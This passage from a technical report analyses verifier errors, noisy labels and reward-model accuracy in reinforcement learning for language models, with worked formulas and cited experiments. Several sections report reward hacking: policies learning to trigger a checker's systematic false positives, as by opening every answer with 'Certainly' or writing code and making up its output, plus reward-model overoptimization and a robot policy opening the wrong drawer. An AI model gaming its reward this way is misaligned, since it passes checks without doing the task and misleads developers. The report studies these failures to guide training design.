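For example, in the research-reproduction task mentioned earlier, 12 models from a three-year span tried to repeat a 2018 experiment on AI debate. In that experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows by taking turns revealing pixels, and a judge that sees only six pixels picks the winner. The researcher who set the task listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. Each model had three attempts.

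The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, nearly three years before GPT-5. GPT-3.5 could define the image classifier but not the rest, o1 built a working debate in one of three attempts, and o3 came close but made subtle errors. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed a pass-or-fail test of the whole experiment, which made the ability seem to appear suddenly. For most of those years, that test would have given GRPO no training signal, whereas the checklist could have rewarded partial progress as soon as attempts began to differ.

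This is a serious objection to treating a low verifiability score as permanent, though it is based on only one task. The researcher could write the checklist because the original experiment had been published and its correct design was known. It may be impossible to write such a checklist for research that nobody has done before.

Better attempts can also make a task harder to verify. Anyone could see that the earliest models' code was broken. One of the later errors was a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete, which a reviewer could easily overlook. A verifiability score should therefore record which models' answers the checker graded, and when.

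### Keeping a profile instead

A developer can also keep the measures separate and describe each task with a profile. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has gradually moved in this direction. It started with a single number, the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

Human working time is a useful but uneven guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems rose much less between 3-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in working time.

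The number also depends heavily on which tasks are in the collection. When METR left out the 34 tasks it had made public, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of those tasks.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), lists attributes of tasks that their length doesn't capture. In its collection, a program scores every task, few tasks punish a single mistake, the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them, and no other agents are involved. Real work is often "messier" in these respects. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the collection but improved on them at a similar pace. A later note by METR (2026) adds how much background knowledge a task requires and how well defined it is. It also points out that developers can turn anything a program can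 grade into a training environment, so it is hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overstate how well models do elsewhere.

In November 2026, METR added tasks that are hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon would have hidden this contrast. But judging evaluations only as useful or not could also hide steady improvement, as the pass-or-fail verdict on the debate experiment did.

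Rating tasks on more attributes doesn't necessarily explain their difficulty better. In one analysis, GPT-5.4 rated METR's older tasks on about 25 attributes, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score. Almost none of the attributes predicted which tasks were harder or easier for four AI models than task length implied. This is weaker evidence against the attributes than it seems, because a program could grade all of those tasks, so they differed little in verifiability.

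The profile below covers the Fibonacci function, the drug question, the short story and the forecast about a bill. All the figures are illustrative, and the cost ratio assumes that a person produces the answer.

| Measure | Fibonacci function | Drug answer | Short story | Bill forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 100% | 82% | 58% | 100%, after the outcome |
| Expert–novice gap in accuracy | 0 points | 30 points | Undefined | 0 points, after the outcome |
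| Work to check one answer | Under a second of computing | 15 minutes of a physician's time | 10 minutes of reading | A few seconds, after the outcome |
| Cost ratio | Below 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Resolution time | None | None, if studies exist | Never resolves | Up to six months |
| Resolved fraction | 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Source of partial credit | Share of tests passed | Points on a rubric | Readers' rankings | Brier score |

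The story has a much lower cost ratio than the drug answer, but experts disagree about it far more. Apart from the wait, the forecast looks nearly as easy to verify as the Fibonacci function. Averaging the rows would therefore place the forecast near the top, even though a developer may have to wait six months for the first grade.

A profile is harder to use than a score because it doesn't rank the tasks. A developer has to decide which weaknesses rule a task out and which can be fixed with money or time. For the forecast, replaying past questions can remove most of the wait, so a pass mark for resolution time would rule out a task that developers have already trained on successfully. A pass mark for grading accuracy is easier to justify, but the right level depends on how much error training can tolerate.

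## How much error in the reward signal training can survive

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. J combines the two:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. J is then 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is the difference between a right answer's 70% chance of earning the reward and a wrong answer's 20% chance. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts everything or decides by coin toss. It is negative for a checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

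J can be reasonably high even when most of the rewards go to wrong answers. If a policy gets 10 of 100 answers right, this checker accepts 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A checker that rejected all 100 would be more accurate (90% against 79%) but would provide no training signal.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and cites measurements for two kinds of checker on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, giving a J of about 0.90. An LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

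### The threshold at zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that if a verifier's errors are random, the sign of J decides whether training helps. The argument for GRPO has four steps:

1. On average, a right answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The gap between them is J.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. The average advantage of right answers therefore exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ.
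3. The optimizer makes answers with higher advantages more likely. If p is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, p changes at the rate −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)².
4. Everything in that expression except J is positive as long as the policy gives some right and some wrong answers. So p falls when J is positive, stays put when J is zero and rises when J is negative.

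In this model, any positive J eventually gets rid of the wrong answers, and errors only slow training down. The size of the slowdown depends on how many answers are wrong. By the formula, the checker with a J of 0.5 trains at half the speed of a perfect one when half the answers are wrong, but at about a third of the speed when a tenth are. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as the answers improve, which magnifies the remaining differences, but false rejections keep σ large.

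The model rests on the assumptions that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, that each prompt can be treated separately, that updates are small, and that training follows the average over many answers. Single updates often point the wrong way, because random errors cancel out only over many groups of answers. In a group with one right answer and seven wrong ones, the example checker will reject the right answer and accept at least one wrong answer 24% of the time.

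Many training recipes also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty and a positive J, p settles between zero and its starting value, at a level that depends on J. A noisy checker can therefore cause a loss that longer training won't remove.

To test the threshold, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems with eight answers per prompt. Unit tests checked each answer, and a program then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

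| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The boundary in the experiment matches the theory's prediction. Training with a J of zero left the model almost unchanged, while a J only slightly below zero made its performance collapse. Part of that collapse may have come from the training software, which added false negatives by giving no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit. The experiment gives less support to the claim that noisy training reaches the same end point. With a J of 0.7, the model finished 2.2 points behind the one trained with a perfect checker, and the runs were too short to show whether it would have caught up.

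The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for the late stages of training, but that result favours a checker with no false negatives. The σ in the formula explains the difference better. When 87% of answers are wrong, a checker that accepts most of the wrong ones produces rewards with a much larger standard deviation, so its push towards right answers is less than half as strong.

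Other experiments fit the threshold less closely. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed (J = 0.2). It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed (J = 0.4).

In a well-known case, random rewards, which have a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete more than half of them word for word when given the first 60% of each. GRPO's limits on each update may also have amplified useful habits the model already had. The gains largely vanished on newer problems, so they are poor evidence that a model can learn anything from a checker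 with a J of zero.

### What agreement can and can't show about J

Measuring J requires answers already known to be right or wrong. More often, developers have only verdicts from several raters, which they can use to calculate kappa, the agreement beyond chance. Under strict conditions, they can work out the magnitude of J from kappa.

Suppose two raters each misjudge a share e of right answers and the same share of wrong answers, their errors are independent, and half the answers are right. Then J = 1 − 2e for each rater. As in the formula for the agreement ceiling, they agree at the rate

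Pₒ = (1 − e)² + e² = (1 + J²)/2

Each rater accepts half of the answers, so chance agreement is 1/2, and

κ = (Pₒ − 1/2) / (1/2) = J²

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the people who compared arguments for persuasiveness had a kappa of 0.12. If their errors met these conditions, J would be about 0.35, well above zero, so even raters who agree this little could provide a usable training signal.

As with the ceiling formula, there are two solutions, so a kappa of 0.25 could mean a J of 0.5 or −0.5. Shared errors also make this formula invalid, and they can hide a negative J. For example, two graders might approve any answer that sounds confident, when 60% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones do. They would agree on every answer, so kappa would be 1, but J would be −0.1, and training on their verdicts would make the policy worse. Agreement alone therefore can't show that J is positive.

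Adding more graders of the same kind doesn't solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis of nine leading LLM judges whose errors overlapped so much that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

A modest set of answers already known to be right or wrong is more useful. If the example checker grades 100 of each, the 95% margin of error on its J of 0.5 is about 0.12. That is enough to establish that J is positive for answers like those in the sample, but it doesn't establish this for answers the policy learns to write later.

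### The dispute over wrong labels

Answer keys in real datasets contain mistakes. These differ from random flips because the same mistake recurs every time the prompt comes up. Researchers simulate them by replacing some correct reference answers, or labels, with wrong ones. Two papers that did this reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that in most settings models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with none. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that wrong labels reduced performance at every level they tested, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

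| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang (maths experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Training problems | Up to 2,048 each in maths, science and graph puzzles | About 12,800 in maths |
| Source of wrong labels | The model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts | A wrong answer from the same model |
| Check that they were wrong | Automatic checker | Automatic checker, GPT-5 models and people |
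| Updates | 496, about 15 passes through the data | About 600, three passes |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |

Gupta and Joshi reconcile much of the wider literature by separating labels flipped at random from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Random flips seem to harm training less. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code. Its score stayed within about one point of the clean result with up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%, although the margins of error allow larger losses. But the distinction can't resolve Rahman and colleagues' disagreement with Zhu and Kang, because both groups took their wrong labels from the model's own mistakes.

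One difference is that some of the labels counted as wrong were correct. Zhu and Kang checked a dataset from an earlier study that had reported large gains from supposedly incorrect labels. They found that 16.4% of those labels were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker hadn't recognised the same answer written another way. Rahman and colleagues also relied on an automatic checker, so they may have had the same problem. But if 16.4% of their wrong labels were correct, the true share of wrong labels would be about 25% instead of 30%, and about 59% instead of 70%, which is too small a change to explain the results.

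The papers also use different measures of success. Rahman and colleagues mostly ask whether the model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask how far it falls short of clean training. The same run can improve a model and still fall short of clean training. Zhu and Kang's model, trained with every label wrong, still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts.

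How much the models could learn from correct labels most likely explains the rest. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen models trained on eight maths problems did about as well as those trained on 2,048. With 70% of the labels wrong, more than 600 problems still had correct ones, far more than the models seemed to need. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully, and it also deteriorated once half the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times higher and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With clean labels, their model kept improving until about update 600, while the model with only wrong labels peaked near update 200 and then declined. Training on clean labels was therefore still helping after training on wrong ones had started to do harm. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove this explanation.

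A further experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that tolerance of wrong labels depends heavily on what the model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training on 52 billion tokens of maths text, followed by worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong, which the standard Llama model could not do.

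Zhu and Kang have the stronger evidence for a developer deciding whether to clean a dataset, because they also tested real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Still, "destructive" seems too strong for the 1.5 points that their maths model lost when 10% of the labels were wrong.

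### Why a wrong label can do more than waste a prompt

J helps to explain what a wrong label does to its own prompt. The checker now rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 100%. If a share f of the policy's wrong answers happen to match the bad label, the false-positive rate is f, and

J = 1 − f − 1 = −f

When a prompt's label is wrong and the policy never gives the labelled answer, J is zero, every attempt fails and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the policy does give that answer, J is negative and training reinforces the mistake. A high average J across the dataset doesn't prevent this, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Zhu and Kang's policy earned 149% more reward from wrong labels than from correct ones because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make.

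In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems, and the wrong labels were either text the model was unlikely to write or wrong answers it was giving at the time. The scores are averages over six maths tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8.

| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model is unlikely to give | The model's own wrong answers |
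|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model's own mistakes did more harm at every level, though by less than two points in the middle rows. At 90% they left the model worse than before training. The drop from 44.5 to 38.7 is surprisingly large if those labels only waste prompts, since 560 of the 800 problems still had correct labels. With so few problems, some of the drop may be variation between runs.

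Training survives negative J on some prompts because what the policy learns from the other prompts carries over to them. Yang and colleagues tracked the policy's most common answer to each problem when half the labels were wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of these answers rose at a similar pace on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind only later.

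They use this early period to repair the labels. Their method replaces a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and has stayed the same over time. With half the labels wrong, it raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were answers the model was unlikely to give. When 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, the score reached only 25.1, about the same as without training.

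This seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang, who tried five improved versions of GRPO and found that none helped consistently. With half the labels wrong, all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels. But those versions change how the policy learns from a reward and leave the wrong label in place. One corrects for a known rate of random errors, and it failed even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. Replacing the label removes the source of the error, as checking the data by hand would, but it works only if the policy's most common answer is right.

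### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer, such as a word or a format. Over many attempts, random false positives reward all wrong answers equally, so the policy gains nothing by preferring one kind of wrong answer. Systematic false positives reward a particular kind of wrong answer every time.

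Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 2% of wrong answers contain it. Its false-positive rate is 2% and its J is 0.98. If the policy learns to begin every answer with that word, the checker will accept everything and J will be zero. The original measurement was correct, but only for answers that the policy no longer gives.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates. With a perfect checker, the models went from solving about 20% of the sums to about 90%. The researchers then added one type of error at a time.

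| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of verdicts on right answers, or on wrong ones, at random | Slower, with a similar final result in most runs |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalls below the clean result |
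| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

The policies learned to avoid the systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model started answering in Chinese and kept improving, even though the false-negative rate was near 100% at first. Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Once a policy had learned to trigger them, nearly every answer earned the reward, which left little difference in reward to learn from. In the "python" case, the model started writing code and making up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

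Training could go worse with a checker that made fewer errors. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, training stalled. They then accepted near misses on only one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that passed. The results were worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the rewards now pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. A developer who compared the two checkers by J before training would have chosen the more harmful one.

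The researchers planted these errors, but ordinary checkers make systematic ones too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, a 2026 audit of maths checkers, Gupta and Joshi rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms, so any rejection was a false negative. They report that four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and that spaces and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

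Some systematic false positives stay harmless because the policy doesn't learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run on MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose original tests accepted 15.3% of the answers that stricter tests rejected. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 updates. But in the arithmetic experiments, a checker with a very low initial false-positive rate could cause a complete collapse.

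## Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training

Two error rates are enough to describe a checker that returns only pass or fail. A reward model gives scores on a continuous scale, so developers usually judge it by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Benchmarks rank reward models by this number, and developers often pick one from near the top, which makes sense only if a more accurate reward model trains a better policy.

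### How researchers measure overoptimization

To find out whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training, researchers train a policy against the reward model and plot the proxy reward and the gold reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Overoptimization begins at the peak of the gold curve, and the height of that peak is the most the policy could have gained from this reward model.

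In the curve d(α − βd) that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling in 2022, d is the square root of the KL divergence, which follows directly from the number of answers drawn:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers.

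| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Picking the best of 60,000 answers with this proxy gives a worse result than picking the best of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000.

The distances are comparable only within one training method, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n does for the same gain. In those experiments, a penalty on distance made the policy stop earlier on the same gold curve but didn't raise the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate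 reward model. It uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score.

Gao and colleagues also looked at whether a reward model's prediction error on held-out pairs determines how well it holds up under optimization, regardless of the model size and training data behind that error. They found weak evidence that it does. Their reward models all had the same architecture and were trained with the same gold scorer, so they differed in little besides quality. But developers usually choose among reward models that differ in many other ways.

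### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested eight strong reward models that were well matched to the policy. Their accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but after training with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, the policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model produced the best policy. The correlation between accuracy and policy score was −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. The benchmark may still identify poor reward models, but it didn't help in choosing among these good ones.

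One likely reason is that benchmarks don't test reward models on the answers they score during training, which are the policy's own answers to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other prompts, or on answers from other models, may therefore be misleading.

Benchmarks closer to the task seem to predict training results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one policy against each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a benchmark built around individual users' preferences. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving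 a verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted training results weakly, but a score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. Each of these papers introduced the measure it found to predict best, so independent tests would be useful.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Ranking accuracy also counts every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors do no harm and a few speed training up. In the simplest version of their analysis, training pushes the policy towards or away from each answer with a force of

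push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and poor ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, nearly 18 times as strong. Training therefore makes mediocre answers more and more common. Once the policy gives almost nothing else, its average reward is close to 0.8 and there is little push in any direction.

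If a faulty reward model also gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98 and only the excellent answer scores above it, so the policy moves straight towards that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that training with the accurate reward can be slower by any amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the bad answer |
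| A common bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually harmless: training makes the answer rarer anyway |
| An answer the policy hardly ever gives gets a wrong score | Usually harmless: the push is tiny |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can help: the policy moves past it |

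An error's row depends on the starting policy. A reward model that overrates answers in verse does no harm to a policy that never writes verse, but it could ruin one that often does. Testing the reward model alone can't show which case applies.

The proofs cover a single prompt and assume that training follows exact averages. Real training draws only a few answers at a time, which weakens the case that errors can help. In the example, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no excellent answer. The faulty reward model gives every answer in such a group −1, so the policy learns nothing from it. The accurate reward would at least have moved the policy from poor answers to mediocre ones.

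Shang and colleagues found that the problem can arise in practice when a reward gives partial credit. They trained a small Qwen model on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, training with partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while training with the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards worked. Partial credit can still help when a policy almost never succeeds fully. The paper cites an earlier study that got better results by starting with partial credit and later switching to an all-or-nothing reward.

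### Adjusting accuracy for harmless errors

If some errors are harmless, a better measure would exclude them. Shang and colleagues' adjusted accuracy doesn't count a misordered pair as an error when the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average score. Suppose the average is 5. If the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 4, the pair is an error under plain accuracy but not under adjusted accuracy, because training will discourage both answers. If they score 6 and 7, the pair is an error under both measures.

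The team trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward. They compared each reward model's accuracy with the gain in gold reward using rank correlation, which measures only how similarly the two order the reward models.

Adjusted accuracy usually correlated better with the gains than plain accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest adjusted accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so even the best of these results is weak evidence for any one language model. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently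 help.

These figures also come from favourable conditions, because the researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts and used the same gold scorer to judge both the reward models and the trained policies. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicted the gains much less well. A benchmark score alone is therefore likely to be a poor guide to which reward model will train the best policy.

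### Accuracy among the best answers

Training makes highly scored answers more common, so errors in their scores should matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how much more these errors matter. They rank the starting policy's answers by true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that training finds the best trade-off between reward and distance from that policy. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the proxy score and a smaller β means stronger optimization. This factor grows exponentially with the score, so errors near the top of the score range dominate.

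Two hypothetical reward models each reverse the order of 30% of the answers and rank everything else correctly. One reverses the worst 30% and the other the best 30%. Each model misorders a pair only if both answers are in the part it reverses, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so both have a ranking accuracy of 91%. The table shows the results of applying Zhang and colleagues' formula to them. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the starting policy.

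| KL divergence | Win rate, perfect ranking | Win rate, worst 30% reversed | Win rate, best 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 80.7% | 80.5% | 75.0% |
| 1.20 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 77.6% |
| 2.00 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 74.9% |
| 2.91 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 72.0% |

Reversing the order of the worst answers has almost no effect on performance, but reversing the order of the best ones causes overoptimization, in which performance peaks at a KL divergence of about 1.2 and then declines towards 70%. Zhang and colleagues also find that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can come close to the ideal curve at moderate KL divergences, even if it misgrades the rest.

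This result and the finding that errors on rare answers are harmless apply to different amounts of training. They seem to contradict each other because excellent answers are usually rare at the start. Shang and colleagues show that an error on a rare answer has little effect over a limited time if the answer is rare enough. Zhang and colleagues consider the end point of training, by which time the rare answers with high scores have become common, so errors on them can spoil the result. A short run may end before that happens.

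The formula assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality. In practice, reward models also respond to features such as length or tone, so two equally good answers can get different scores. Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some support to the idea when these assumptions don't hold. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and refine them by identifying what distinguished the answers in a pair. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting scores. On medical questions, the trained model beat a stronger reference model 22.4% of the time when the refinement used a pair of good answers and 26.5% when it used a pair of great ones. Using four diverse pairs of great answers raised this to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, which could favour its own rubrics, but scores on the physician-written HealthBench criteria rose in the same order.

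An average can also hide errors on a particular kind of answer. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored attempts from camera images. Before training, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time. Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 53.9%, barely better than chance.

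Training with the reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. A gold curve of the success rate would have shown steady improvement, so a developer could have checked both that curve and the reward model's accuracy and still missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

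### Three proxies with different accuracy

Accuracy looks like a more useful predictor when it differs a lot between reward models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares methods that prepare a policy for errors in its reward model. It repeats the comparison with three proxy reward models, training the same half-billion-parameter policy each time. The same gold scorer judged all three proxies on 5,000 pairs of answers.

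| Proxy | Agreement with gold scorer | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 73.6% | Strongest: the proxy score stays optimistic while gold scores separate sharply between methods |
| The same model after training on 20,000 gold-labelled pairs | 85.7% | Moderate: several gold curves peak, then flatten or fall |
| Larger reward model | 95.2% | Slight: raising the proxy score also raises the gold score, and all methods give similar results |

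With the middle proxy, ordinary GRPO reached its best gold score at a KL divergence of about 39. Best-of-n sampling would have to draw more than 10¹⁷ answers to reach the same divergence, so KL distances from different methods shouldn't be plotted on one axis. The team's method adds a bonus for highly scored answers that the policy rarely gives, and it raised the peak gold score from 1.27 to 1.43.

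Three proxies on one set of chat prompts are weak evidence, even though their order is what one would hope for. Two of them are the same model before and after extra training on the gold scorer's verdicts, so they differ mainly in how well they imitate the gold scorer, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The 13 reward models in the study by Shang and colleagues came from many sources, and their accuracy predicted little. Accuracy may be a fair guide to whether more data has improved a given reward model but a poor guide for choosing among unrelated ones.

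### Disagreement as a warning

Developers rarely have a gold scorer for a real task, so a warning sign that doesn't need one would be useful. The obvious candidate is disagreement, either between the people who label the training prompts or between several reward models.

Human disagreement shows where labels are unreliable, but overoptimization can occur without it. Gao and colleagues used a gold scorer to label every pair, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The labels therefore contained no disagreement, but the gold reward still fell because the proxy imitated the gold scorer imperfectly. People can also make the same errors, so a prompt on which they agree may be no safer to train on than one on which they disagree.

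Disagreement between reward models at least concerns the scores the policy will exploit. If several models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly will probably get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using several reward models together for this reason. One way is to subtract a penalty from the average score when the models disagree.

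Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what such a penalty misses. Suppose m judges each make errors with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. Then

error variance of the average score = (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

expected disagreement = (m − 1)(1 − ρ) / m

Five judges with independent errors have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and their average has an error variance of 0.2. If the correlation between their errors rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error variance of the average rises to 0.92. The judges then look far more reliable even though their average is much less accurate. The two quantities always add up to 1 here, so for judges of a given quality, less disagreement means a larger shared error.

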